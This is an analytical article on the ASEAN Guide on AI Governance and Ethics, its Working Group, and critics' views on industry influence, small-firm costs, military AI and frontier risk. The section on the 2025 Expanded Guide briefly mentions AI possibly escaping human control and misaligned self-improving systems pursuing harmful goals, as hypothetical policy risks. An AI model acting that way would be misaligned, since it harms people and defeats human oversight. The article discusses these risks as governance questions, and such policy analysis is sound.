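# Assessments and criticisms of the ASEAN AI Governance Guide and Working Group

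## What the Guide and the Working Group are, and who was consulted on the 2023 draft

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide) is a voluntary handbook on how organisations in Southeast Asia should manage the artificial intelligence they build or use. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it in Singapore in February 2024. In their joint statement, they also welcomed a recommendation to set up the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (the Working Group), a body of officials to carry the work forward (ASEAN, 2024). Critics have since argued that unenforced guidance will change little, that technology companies had too much say in the Guide, that poorer member states lack the means to use it, and that the Guide neglects the most capable AI systems. Its defenders reply that ten very different governments could not have agreed on anything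 stricter.

### An association without a legislature

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967. It had ten members when the Guide appeared, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. ASEAN has no lawmaking power, so the frequent comparison with the European Union (EU), which has a parliament that passes laws and a court that enforces them, is misleading for AI policy. ASEAN's secretariat in Jakarta organises meetings and prepares papers, but it cannot fine a company or overrule a minister.

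ASEAN's members decide by consultation and consensus, a rule they wrote into the ASEAN Charter of 2007 along with a promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Instead of voting, officials normally circulate a text until no government objects, so one government can hold up a clause that the other nine want. A regional ban on some use of AI would have needed the assent of every member, including any that wanted to use AI in that way.

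ASEAN members can also make binding rules by treaty, as they intend to do with the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a digital trade pact they began negotiating in 2023. For AI, they chose soft law in 2024, meaning a text that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Members also differed a good deal in what they could have carried out. In slides from May 2026 on Development Asia (2026), a knowledge site of the Asian Development Bank, the presenter still describes "varying levels of AI maturity" among them.

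### What is in the Guide

The Guide is primarily for organisations, both the developers who build AI systems and the "deployers" who use them, such as hospitals, banks and online shops. Two sections near the end make recommendations to governments. The Guide covers commercial, non-military uses, and only what it calls "traditional" AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict. For generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, it lists six risks and recommends that ASEAN write separate guidance, which ASEAN did in 2025. Despite this limit, one of the Guide's six case studies describes how the Singapore government approves products built on large language models, which are generative AI.

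The Guide rests on seven principles:

| Principle | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose that AI is in use, and give reasons for its decisions that people can follow |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias against particular groups, and correct it |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before launch, defend the system against attack, and let people step in |
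| Human-centricity | Design for the user's benefit, without manipulative tricks |
| Privacy and data governance | Obey data protection law and collect no unnecessary data |
| Accountability and integrity | Make clear who is responsible, and record and correct errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Check that the system copes with unexpected inputs |

The Guide turns these into tasks in four areas of internal governance. An organisation sets up oversight, such as an ethics committee with members from several disciplines, though the Guide says this may be too onerous for a small firm. It decides how far humans should be involved in the system's decisions. It manages the system from data collection to monitoring after launch, and it communicates with the people the system affects.

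The Guide makes five national recommendations to governments: train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote governance tools among businesses, and raise public awareness. None of the five is to pass an AI law or appoint an AI regulator.

The Working Group is one of the regional recommendations. ASEAN proposed that representatives of every member state roll out the Guide, develop regional tools, help members that want to adopt parts of the text, and suggest updates as the technology changes, consulting industry "where appropriate". The list of duties is open-ended but includes nothing like inspection or enforcement. The group dates from a meeting in Phnom Penh in March 2024, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a web page of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which chairs the group.

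### A loan-scoring tool under the Guide

The Guide lists creditworthiness tools among the uses of AI that can perpetuate past discrimination, but it gives no worked example of a bank using software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It does contain all the material needed for one. Much of this is in an annex, a risk assessment template of 39 questions, most with suggestions and all with a blank space for the answer.

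The bank first writes down what the tool is for, such as faster decisions or fewer defaults, and checks that the expected benefits exceed the costs. It also decides which staff are responsible for the business rules and which for the data and security.

The bank then rates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. A wrong refusal can leave a family without a house or a shop without stock, so the bank would probably rate the severity high. The likelihood depends on how well the tool performs. The Guide gives no threshold or formula for either rating, because it leaves each sector to define harm. It defines minimal risk as low severity and low likelihood, and high risk as high severity "and/or" high likelihood. Read literally, on a two-by-two grid, these definitions leave no room for the third level, medium risk, and a bank should classify a severe but unlikely harm as high risk. But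 the Guide later recommends the strictest form of human control for systems where severity *and* likelihood are high, and a bank that preferred lighter supervision could cite that sentence.

The rating feeds into a choice among three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** the tool supplies a score and a loan officer decides.
- **Human over the loop:** the tool decides, and the officer monitors it and can intervene.
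- **Human out of the loop:** the tool decides alone, and nobody can override it.

If a loan tool was likely to cause severe harm, the bank would put a human in the loop. The Guide also warns of a risk that applies here. An officer who has seen hundreds of accurate scores may get used to clicking "approve" without really reviewing them, and so miss the occasional error.

If a bank's past loans went mostly to salaried men in cities, a tool trained on those loans will judge women and market traders on little evidence. The Guide calls this representation bias, and uses "proxy bias" for cases where another feature, such as a postcode, stands in for ethnicity. The bank should keep gender and ethnicity out of the scoring as far as reasonable, but use them afterwards to check whether one group fares worse. Monitoring continues after launch because next year's applicants may not resemble those in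 the training data.

Finally, the bank tells the applicant that AI played a part in the decision and gives a reason the applicant can act on. The Guide's sample wording fits a loan: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The bank also opens a channel for complaints. If the bank had let the tool decide alone, it would be "reasonable" under the Guide to offer a review by a human.

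The bank does not report to an authority at any step. It keeps the completed template for audits and in case a customer challenges a decision, but the Guide contains no instruction to send it to a regulator, the ASEAN secretariat or the Working Group, and there is no penalty for not filling it in. Most of the template's suggestions begin with the word "Consider", and the bank may conclude that a question does not apply to its business. The bank must still follow national law, including data protection law and the banking supervisor's requirements, so any duty to report has to come from national rules. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and attaches legal duties to it.

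### The draft that Reuters saw

The EU had wanted Asian governments to adopt something closer to its own law. In July 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Reuters reported in *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries* that the EU and its member states had sent officials to talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, hoped to see the EU's rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad, as its data protection law had been. Seven people close to the talks said the reception was lukewarm. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation, and Southeast Asian governments were already drawing up voluntary guidelines.

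Three months later Reuters saw a confidential draft of the Guide. On 11 October 2023 it reported in *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* that the draft was circulating among technology companies for feedback, and named Meta, IBM and Google as recipients. The draft had no "unacceptable risk" category, under which the EU's AI Act bans some uses outright. It left the details of risk assessment to companies and local regulators.

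Stephen Braim, IBM's vice-president for government affairs in Asia, was pleased that the text aligned closely with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also voluntary. Meta and Google did not respond to Reuters. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. The European Commission sounded milder than van Huffelen had in the summer. Its spokesperson said it wanted "similar principles" but not full harmonisation.

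### Did the companies change the text?

The charge that industry had shaped the Guide began with the Reuters report and soon became more definite as it was repeated. In *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*, Access Partnership first wrote that the draft had "reportedly" been shaped with input from Meta, IBM and Google, but later in the article it stated without qualification that the Guide was "shaped in collaboration with tech giants". Access Partnership is a consultancy that works with the ASEAN secretariat, so it was better placed than most to know, but it doesn't identify any sentence that a company added or removed.

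*The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024), published in ASEAN's own magazine, lists "extensive consultation with the private sector" among the reasons the Guide is business-friendly. Four of the Guide's six case studies feature companies: the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the accounting and consulting firm EY, the Indonesian app company Gojek, and UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up that predicts hospital bills. Parts of these case studies read like brochures. EY's includes its slogan about building a better working world, and UCARE.AI's describes the company's platform as "award-winning". No one has shown that corporate language also got into the recommendations. None of the four is among the companies Reuters named. Google and IBM appear only in passing, among the examples of documents and software that help explain an AI system's decisions.

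Microsoft's part came later, as "knowledge partner" for a dialogue that ASEAN held on 4 June 2024 to promote the Guide to business, with more than 650 participants. ASEAN's bulletin on the event carries an article by three Microsoft lawyers on how governments should buy AI, which advises them to budget for consumption-based pricing and adopt policies that encourage cloud computing. Microsoft sells both cloud computing and AI, so it was using its good access to argue for its own market. But the article is not evidence that Microsoft influenced the Guide's text, which ministers had endorsed four months earlier. Companies have continued to have this kind of access. IMDA presents the Working Group's June 2025 meeting together with a Microsoft seminar, and its September 2025 meeting together with a training programme held with Google.

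Comparing Reuters' description of the October draft with the Guide published in February gives a rough test of the charge. Both texts are voluntary, take account of cultural differences, provide for a working group and public research funding, and list no forbidden uses. The companies cannot have obtained this light-touch approach by commenting on the draft, because the draft already had it. They may have influenced the Guide in other ways, since a news summary is too coarse to reveal a deleted sentence or a softened verb, and the firms may have talked to officials earlier in 2023. The record shows that companies had access to the draft, but not that any of them obtained a change.

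The text may also be permissive for other reasons. Officials in the region told Reuters in July that they preferred to wait and see, and the consensus rule also makes a strict text less likely. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), a welcome from a lobby group for American companies, attributes the light touch partly to the members' unequal digital readiness and institutional capacity. Wang, in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, a commentary for the London School of Economics, goes further and interprets the Guide as reflecting the region's own interest in letting its firms experiment, even though American companies saw the draft. Wang does not examine what the companies asked for, so the essay is more an argument about ASEAN's motives than a finding about the text.

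Wang writes that, as far as is publicly known, no Chinese technology company received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner. If so, ASEAN consulted a fairly narrow part of industry, which supports the critics' case. IMDA describes a wider exercise, with extensive consultation of member states, industry and "dialogue partners" (outside governments with formal ties to ASEAN), but does not say what any of them contributed.

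### Singapore's hand in the drafting

Singapore's influence is far easier to document. IMDA led the drafting. ASEAN acknowledges in the annex that the risk template was adapted from a self-assessment guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, and the four areas of internal governance have the same headings as Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework. Three of the six case studies are Singaporean, and two of those come from the government. UCARE.AI's entry describes how the company aligned its practices with the Singapore framework. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a consultancy's briefing for business, also highlights the number of Singapore initiatives the drafters cite.

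Singapore's influence may help explain IBM's praise. Access Partnership notes that IMDA and NIST had recently completed a joint mapping between Singapore's AI testing programme and the American framework, so a text built on Singapore's model would probably have looked familiar to an admirer of NIST whether or not IBM had submitted comments. Borrowing from a member government also differs from yielding to a company, since the other nine governments had to accept the result. After publication, critics took up the question of whether a template from the region's richest administration suits its poorest.

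### Who was missing

IMDA's list of those consulted on the Guide does not include civil society, such as rights groups, consumer associations and unions. In their February 2024 statement, the ministers called for greater private-sector participation but did not mention civil society. IMDA lists "Academia and Civil Society" among the Working Group's current partners, but its two examples are the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN created, and UNESCO, a United Nations agency.

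Even so, campaigners seem to have put little on record about the 2023 consultation. The objections that are easy to find came later and concern other texts or ASEAN's digital policy in general. In October 2025 a coalition complained that negotiators were drafting the Digital Economy Framework Agreement without public consultation (Consumers Association of Penang, *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*, 2025). The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Recommendations on the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines* makes a similar complaint about guidelines for digital platforms, where outsiders had very little time to comment on high-level recommendations. The initiative's members include technology companies as well as human rights groups, so such complaints did not come only from campaigners.

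The closest thing to an objection about AI came in February 2026, when Oxfam and four other organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation, criticised civil society's limited role in ASEAN's decisions on digital governance. They urged the secretariat to put people's welfare ahead of corporate interests in AI governance. Their briefing paper, *Rights at the Core* (Oxfam, 2026), covers more than 16 ASEAN frameworks and documents, so its criticism applies to ASEAN's general practice rather than to one draft.

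Campaigners' silence in 2023 is weak evidence that they were content, because the draft was confidential and groups that never received it could not respond to it. ASEAN's leaders have since changed their approach, at least on paper. Their October 2025 declaration on a regional AI safety network named civil society as a partner alongside academia and industry, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

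## First assessments after publication in 2024

Early reactions focused more on whether ten such unequal countries could use the same text than on whom ASEAN had consulted. On the day the ministers' meeting ended, Kristina Fong of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, told CNBC that the Guide's light touch reflected gaps between members in technology, regulation and the rule of law, according to Vietnam Star's republished version of the story. A week later, in DW's *AI regulations* (2024), the Singapore computer scientist Kan Min Yen said strict rules might be too taxing for the region's governments to oversee. DW added that members would struggle to agree on which AI-generated content is harmful, because ASEAN includes liberal democracies and one-party communist states with different censorship laws. The March briefing *ASEAN AI Guide is a modest but notable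 step* (2024) likewise describes a non-binding text as a safe strategy for the region.

Longer assessments followed from Fong, Ngo Di Lan of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, and Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. All three approved of parts of the Guide but disagreed about what it lacked.

### Fong's study: what the Guide gets right

In June 2024, Fong, an economist who had worked in finance and at the World Bank, published the most detailed of these assessments, *From Paper to Practice*. She defends the voluntary approach because she thinks a more ambitious text would not have suited such an unequal region, but she warns that the same flexibility could make the Guide ineffective.

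Fong first praises the Guide for giving the region a common starting point. By her count, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already had policies on AI governance. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned the subject in broader plans, while Brunei and Laos had nothing on it. The four existing policies also differed, from Indonesia's voluntary guidelines for businesses to Thailand's attempt at mandatory standards. A shared minimum could help officials who were starting from nothing and keep the existing policies from diverging further. These benefits were still predictions, since the Guide was four months old and Fong had no example of a government that had changed its policy because of it.

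She also approves of the emphasis on human control, which she compares to a circuit breaker. In her example, a person should be able to take over a self-driving car that starts to behave dangerously. Her praise is a little generous, because the Guide also allows systems to decide alone where the risk is low. Her third point is that the Guide covers the whole chain of AI use, including data, testing, staff training and communication, so that responsibility doesn't rest with the engineers alone.

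### The cost to small firms

Fong's main objection is the cost of following the Guide, which requires people to handle technical checks, risk and compliance. Large companies often employ such people already, while small ones may have to hire consultants. Fong cites a data protection study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that large organisations spend more on compliance in total but small ones spend more per head.

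She also cites figures from finance, where new technology has already raised these costs. In a 2023 Thomson Reuters survey, a third of firms expected their compliance teams to grow over the following year, and 61% expected senior compliance staff to cost more. Spending too little on compliance can also be expensive. In a PwC survey, 16% of firms said their worst recent data breach cost between $500,000 and $999,000, and another 16% said it cost between $1 million and $9 million.

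None of these surveys measured the cost of following the Guide. They cover privacy law and financial regulation, which firms must obey, but a small firm can ignore the Guide if it is too expensive to follow. The objection becomes stronger once customers, investors or foreign partners start to expect compliance. Fong argues that a reputation for safe AI could give a company an advantage abroad. If she is right, large firms will more easily afford that advantage, and the Guide could widen the gap between large and small firms even though it is voluntary.

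ASEAN acknowledges in the Guide that governance can become expensive when staff do too many of the checks by hand. The Guide recommends software that records where a model's data came from or tests the model for bias, and suggests that governments subsidise training in such tools. Fong would go further, with temporary tax breaks or matching grants for small firms. She would also let companies phase in the safeguards, with risk determining which come first. They could start with the uses that could do most harm, the most sensitive data, or industries such as finance and healthcare. The Guide, by contrast, uses a firm's risk rating mainly to decide how closely people should supervise a system.

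Tech for Good Institute's *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN* makes the same case about small firms as Fong, down to the time-limited tax breaks and matching grants. Because the overlap is so close, the paper is better read as agreement with Fong than as separate evidence.

### Too few specialists

Funding alone would not be enough without qualified people to hire. Fong cites an estimate by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity, that the world was short of four million cybersecurity workers in 2023, 12.6% more than a year earlier. The Asia-Pacific accounted for 2.7 million of the shortage. In a survey by ISACA, another professional association, 41% of vacancies in privacy work took more than three months to fill.

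These figures make a shortage in Southeast Asia likely but do not measure it, because they cover the whole Asia-Pacific, which includes much larger labour markets. They also cover related professions rather than AI governance itself. In the ISC2 survey, 47% of respondents reported layoffs, budget cuts, hiring freezes or other cutbacks in their organisations, so some employers were short of security staff partly by choice. Fong concludes that governments should raise the profession's standing and fund training, including in red teaming, where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do.

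She also asks whether governments and businesses were equally ready. In the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, Singapore led Southeast Asia and was well ahead of Japan, China and South Korea. Malaysia came second in the region. The order was almost reversed in a survey of companies by Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, which classed 71% of firms in Indonesia, 69% in Vietnam and 64% in Thailand as fully or moderately prepared for AI, against 61% in the Philippines, 48% in Singapore and 46% in Malaysia. Fong concludes that good public institutions do not guarantee prepared companies, and that some companies may be ahead of their governments.

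The Cisco figures are weak evidence for that argument. As Fong acknowledges in a footnote, they record how executives responsible for AI rated their own organisations. An executive in Singapore may have had a stricter idea of "prepared" than one in Jakarta. The survey also covered only organisations with 500 or more employees, so it provides little evidence about the small firms that worry Fong most. Her chart has no Cisco results for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, the last three of which have some of the region's weakest institutions.

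### Remedies after harm

The Guide aims to prevent harm through careful design. Fong points out that this does little for people whom AI has already harmed and nothing to stop people who intend harm. A gang that clones voices to defraud pensioners, for example, will not complete a risk template. She therefore wants more *ex-post* regulation, which gives victims a remedy after the harm. She suggests first adding AI-generated content to existing copyright law, which would be quicker than drafting a new statute. She would also keep electronic commerce law up to date and strengthen the police and regulators who enforce it.

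ASEAN does address the question in the part of the Guide on generative AI. It calls the allocation of responsibility and liability an area "worth exploring" and suggests that policymakers and developers work out a framework together. In 2024, however, victims could still rely only on existing national law.

This was not much for some members, as Fong shows with World Bank rankings from 2021. The scores are percentiles, so a country at 89 ranks above 89% of those in the index.

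| Members | Rule of law | Regulatory quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-income members, average | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Upper-middle-income members, average | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| Vietnam | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| Laos | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| Cambodia | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Myanmar | 5.8 | 11.5 |

These numbers support her point about inequality but weaken the case for her remedy, because a right to sue is of little use where courts are weak. Fong accepts that after-the-fact regulation may be viable only in the more developed members for now, and she advises the others to build the basic laws first. In *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (2023), written before the Guide came out, she had listed the laws still missing: data protection in Brunei and Myanmar, cybersecurity in Cambodia and Myanmar, and consumer protection for online purchases in Brunei and Laos. She hoped then that the Guide would set a timeline for filling such gaps, but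 none of its five national recommendations contains one.

Passing more laws also carries risks. Fong noted in 2023 that people may see the enforcement of laws against false content as an attack on their rights, and that Malaysia repealed its 2018 Anti-Fake News Act after only a year. Her 2024 study also describes harms that would be hard to identify in court or on a company's risk form, such as people losing the habit of critical thinking or trusting a chatbot because it seems to empathise. To address these harms, she recommends that governments monitor changes across society and share their findings with developers.

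### Ngo's treaty and the consensus rule

In *Beyond the Guide*, a 2024 article for the commentary site Fulcrum, Ngo Di Lan welcomes the Guide as a first step and calls its risk-based approach to human oversight "highly appropriate", but doubts that voluntary guidance is enough. He proposes that ASEAN members start talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, particularly AI with military uses. He worries most about autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which could start or escalate a war by accident. The agreement would also cover data governance, biased algorithms and the use of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in critical decisions.

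Ngo calls such a treaty necessary to reduce AI's "existential risks", a term that usually means threats to humanity's survival, but he does not explain how AI would pose such a threat. The dangers he describes in detail, such as an accidental war between neighbours, are serious enough to justify an agreement on their own. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a treaty among Southeast Asian states could restrict how people in the region use the models but would have little influence over how the companies develop them.

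His list of subjects also makes agreement harder. A treaty on weapons would need the defence ministries as well as the digital ones, and adding data and bias would bring in several more departments in each country, any of which might object. Ngo admits that binding measures would be "far more challenging" to agree than guidance, but the Fulcrum article contains no plan for overcoming a government's objections. In an April 2024 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he suggested a separate code for military AI that would be narrow and "non-controversial" but would still ban high-risk uses. Those two aims conflict, since governments are most likely to dispute a ban. The same article explains how AI could help members predict incidents in the South China Sea, where several of them have disputes with China. This gives their armed forces a reason to want the technology.

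Ngo offered a better answer a year later in *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, also for the Lowy Institute. This time he left out data and bias and proposed an agreement limited to lethal weapons. It would prohibit systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight, require a human veto over any lethal action, and suspend the riskiest deployments for three to five years. Governments would notify one another of tests and share a hotline for incidents. The agreement would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so willing states could start without the others. He modelled it on the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

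A ratification threshold stops a reluctant government from delaying a treaty after signature, but under the consensus rule all members must first accept the text. The most likely way to reach agreement is for doubtful governments to let the text pass and then not ratify it. Otherwise, the willing states could sign a treaty outside ASEAN, but it would lose much of the regional authority that Ngo wants it to have. The 1995 nuclear treaty used as a precedent was also an easier case than it looks, because none of its signatories had nuclear weapons to give up.

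Military AI is already in use in the region. Priyandita's *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour* reports that Singapore has displayed autonomous ground vehicles and drones, and that Indonesia has bought 13 AI-enabled radars. Priyandita does not describe any of this equipment as choosing human targets by itself, so Ngo's narrower ban might barely affect these forces today, though it would prevent them from adopting such weapons later. In Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025), the analyst Faizal doubted that members would accept limits on their choices in the South China Sea. He cited the slow talks with China on a code of conduct there. Free Malaysia Today reported the following month that those talks had lasted more than two decades.

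The Philippines supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the country did not back a Brazil-led joint statement in September 2025 calling for negotiations. RSIS suggests that the wording, or a lack of time to consult Manila, may explain this. Vietnam, where Ngo works, has signed but not ratified the UN convention under which talks on these weapons take place.

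ASEAN has so far agreed on statements of concern. In February 2025 its defence ministers warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation, and its foreign ministers later expressed concern about autonomous weapons. Ngo treats these statements as groundwork for a treaty. His best argument is the 2025 border fighting between Cambodia and Thailand. He fears that autonomous weapons would leave leaders only seconds to intervene in the next clash. The fighting also shows why a treaty would be hard to reach, since both countries are ASEAN members and would have to accept the text.

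Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks for less: clear national guidelines for soldiers and police, active oversight by parliaments and outside experts, and regional talks in which governments tell one another how they use AI. ASEAN has already subscribed in principle to 11 UN norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, so it could probably agree to similar norms for AI. Such norms would not be binding, which is the weakness Ngo set out to fix.

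### Noor on the business lens

Soon after the Guide appeared, Elina Noor questioned its purpose in *Southeast Asia's digital future should be more than replicas of the past*, arguing that governments were discussing AI too much as a matter of business. She acknowledged that the Guide calls for human-centricity and warns against bias, but doubted whether rules written around profit-driven companies can deliver social equity.

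Noor bases much of her case on the history of data. Colonial officials in Southeast Asia used censuses and maps to sort people into groups, and some of their categories remain in official documents. In Malaysia, she writes, the state usually records only one ethnicity for a child of mixed parentage. A company could carefully test a system for bias between official ethnic groups and still miss bias against people whom those groups misdescribe. Noor also mentions software that masks the accents of Filipino call-centre workers for mostly Western customers. The software may open jobs to more people, but it treats their accents as a defect.

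The Guide's risk template gives her view some support. Its first questions are whether the AI system has a clear purpose, whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether it fits the organisation's "core values and/or societal expectations", and whether it serves the organisation's strategic priorities. Because of the "and/or", a company could answer the third question from its own values alone. But the Guide is written from a business point of view partly because of its audience.

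Noor's proposals are modest compared with her diagnosis. She wants the multidisciplinary advisers that the Guide recommends to include historians, anthropologists and other humanities experts, and she wants ASEAN to put AI on the agenda of its political-security and sociocultural work as well as its economic work. She also wants the region to learn from others with a colonial past, such as the Māori of New Zealand, who built language software under their own rules for data. She does not say who would pay. An anthropologist on the ethics committee would be another expense for the small firms in Fong's study, so the idea may suit governments and large companies better.

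In April 2025 Noor returned to the theme in *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, an essay that covers ASEAN's AI policy in general and does not review the Guide. She criticises an "obsession with growth figures" and asks whether the region should be rushing to build data centres that need so much energy and water in a warming climate. She urges Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, to start from people's needs instead. In one of her examples, engineers in Colombia had planned to automate a traditional form of embroidery. After working with the embroiderers, they built a tool for trying out new patterns instead, because automation would have devalued the women's craft. The example shows how consultation can change a design before a tool is built. But the project was small and its designers and users could meet, and Noor does not explain how a government would get the same result from a foreign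 company with millions of users.

### What Fong and Ngo wanted from the Working Group

Fong and Ngo both hoped that the Working Group would put the Guide into practice, but neither seems to have known that the group already existed. Ngo urged ASEAN to set it up promptly, and Fong still described it as a proposal in a June study, although IMDA dates the group to a meeting in March.

Fong wanted a work plan in which the officials would choose a few priorities according to which uses of AI could do the most harm, and publish dated milestones. They would track each member's progress and help those that had not begun. She thought cybersecurity incidents and cross-border data transfers were especially urgent. She also suggested regional "sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision. If regulators from several countries watched the same trial, they might find it easier to accept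 one another's rules.

Ngo cared more about who would do the work. He proposed that each member appoint an AI ambassador to promote AI governance at home, bring national concerns to the group and deal with ASEAN's outside partners. Like Fong, he wanted the group to monitor progress and share good practice. Appointing ambassadors would cost little, and a named person is easier to hold to account than a ministry. But an ambassador without staff or influence over other departments could do little more than attend meetings, and Ngo did not say what powers the post should have.

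Neither of them proposed giving the group power over a member government. Fong expected each country to apply the Guide in its own way and decide how binding to make it, and she thought it would be "extremely challenging" for all ten to advance together. Even tracking countries' progress could strain the promise of non-interference, because a published comparison would show which ones were behind. Her milestones would at least have let outsiders check whether the group was doing what it had promised. The Guide sets no deadlines for the group, though it suggests guidance on generative AI as a good first project.

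## 2025: generative AI, the Working Group's output and criticism over frontier risk

ASEAN published the Guide more than a year after ChatGPT's public release, but the Guide's main advice did not cover generative AI. According to Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, the first attempt to fill this gap came in May 2024, when ASEAN's science and technology committee and the American aid agency USAID issued a discussion paper on generative AI. In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers launched a fuller supplement, the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI (the Expanded Guide). Critics then turned to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control.

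### Guidance for officials

ASEAN wrote the Expanded Guide for policymakers rather than companies. It takes up the six risks that the Guide had listed:

- persuasive mistakes, such as wrong medical advice, and anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a program as a person
- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- breaches of copyright and other intellectual property
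- leaks of private or confidential information
- bias that a model picks up from its training data

The treatment is uneven. ASEAN names anthropomorphism but explains only the mistakes, although Fong had already warned about misplaced trust in chatbots.

The recommendations cover nine subjects, and ASEAN presents all of them as areas "to explore". ASEAN could hold forums on accountability, where developers, cloud companies, regulators and civil society work out who is responsible for what, and then write a voluntary framework. Developers could tell the businesses that use their models what is in them, like the ingredients on a food label, without giving away trade secrets. To deal with incidents, ASEAN would first agree on what counts as one and how to record it. It could also list preferred testing tools and develop benchmarks, or standard tests, that reflect the region's languages and cultures.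 The benchmarks may be the most useful idea, because a test in English would miss many failures in Khmer or Lao.

Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, is the only outside organisation ASEAN names as an adviser on the text. The Expanded Guide also cites an Accenture report for its estimate of the economic opportunity, nearly S$6 trillion across the Asia-Pacific through 2038, and presents Accenture's internal AI programme as one of its four model cases. This is firmer evidence of industry involvement than any on record for the 2024 Guide, but it does not show which recommendations, if any, Accenture shaped. ASEAN invites civil society to several of the future forums but names no civil society group among those it consulted.

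### Dangerous capabilities "for future consideration"

ASEAN does discuss the dangers that worry the frontier-risk critics, on a single page of the Expanded Guide.

| Danger | ASEAN's description | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | AI could give malicious people dangerous information, for instance on biological weapons | Security guidelines that take account of AI-written phishing and code; nothing on weapons |
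| Loss of control | Experts disagree about whether and when AI could escape human constraint | Share safety and alignment research |
| Misalignment | Self-improving systems might pursue goals in ways that harm people | Share safety and alignment research |
| Wider social effects | AI could disrupt jobs and use more energy and water | Train workers; nothing specific on energy |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. ASEAN accepts that alignment needs more research but limits its own role to bringing researchers together. It would convene forums, help identify regional priorities and connect national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study the risks of advanced models. It does not propose a budget or research programme of its own.

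The Expanded Guide contains no capability thresholds either. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. If a foreign company developed a model that could break into a Thai bank's computers, the Expanded Guide would not oblige the company to test for this ability before release, warn the Thai government or delay the release. After a break-in, the bank might have to report it under existing cybersecurity or privacy law, and ASEAN's work on definitions might make the report easier to compare with one from Malaysia, but neither measure would apply before the attack.

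ASEAN gave two reasons for leaving these matters to the future. It described frontier risks as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time", and it reported a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control. The first reason was weak even when ASEAN published it, because a model does not have to be widespread in a country to do damage there, and one criminal group with access to it anywhere in the world may be enough. The consensus on human control dates from January 2025 and is a poor basis for policy in late 2026, because AI systems have since become far more capable and work with much less supervision.

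### What the Working Group has to show

The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, which supports the digital ministers, oversees the Working Group, according to Chua and colleagues. The group's output is hard to separate from that of ASEAN as a whole. The Expanded Guide seems most likely to be the group's work, since the 2024 Guide had suggested guidance on generative AI as a first project for the group, but ASEAN credits the text to the member states collectively and does not mention the group in it.

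USAID helped develop the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, which ASEAN published in early 2025. The Roadmap sorts countries into three tiers of readiness, makes recommendations for each tier, and includes a self-assessment with 40 criteria. It could have become the basis for the work plan that Fong wanted from the Working Group. By mid-2025, however, ASEAN had neither endorsed nor implemented it, according to Chua and colleagues, and American aid cuts had put future joint projects in doubt. Chua and colleagues suggest that the Working Group use the self-assessment to help define a minimum standard for every member. The standard could include a national AI strategy, voluntary rules covering the whole life of an AI system, and some policy on frontier AI.

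Brunei provides the best evidence that a government has used the Guide. It had no AI governance policy when Fong counted such policies in 2024. A group of 25 experts formed in May of that year and had a draft national guide ready by July. The final version was released in April 2025. The draft's principles resemble ASEAN's seven. Chua and colleagues say this borrowing saved a small administration time and resources, as Fong had predicted. But Brunei's guide is voluntary, like ASEAN's, and it is unclear whether the Working Group had any part in it.

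Judging the group properly would require knowing how many firms have filled in the risk template, what they changed as a result, and which governments asked for help and got it. Outsiders who have only the published guides cannot tell whether anyone's AI has become safer.
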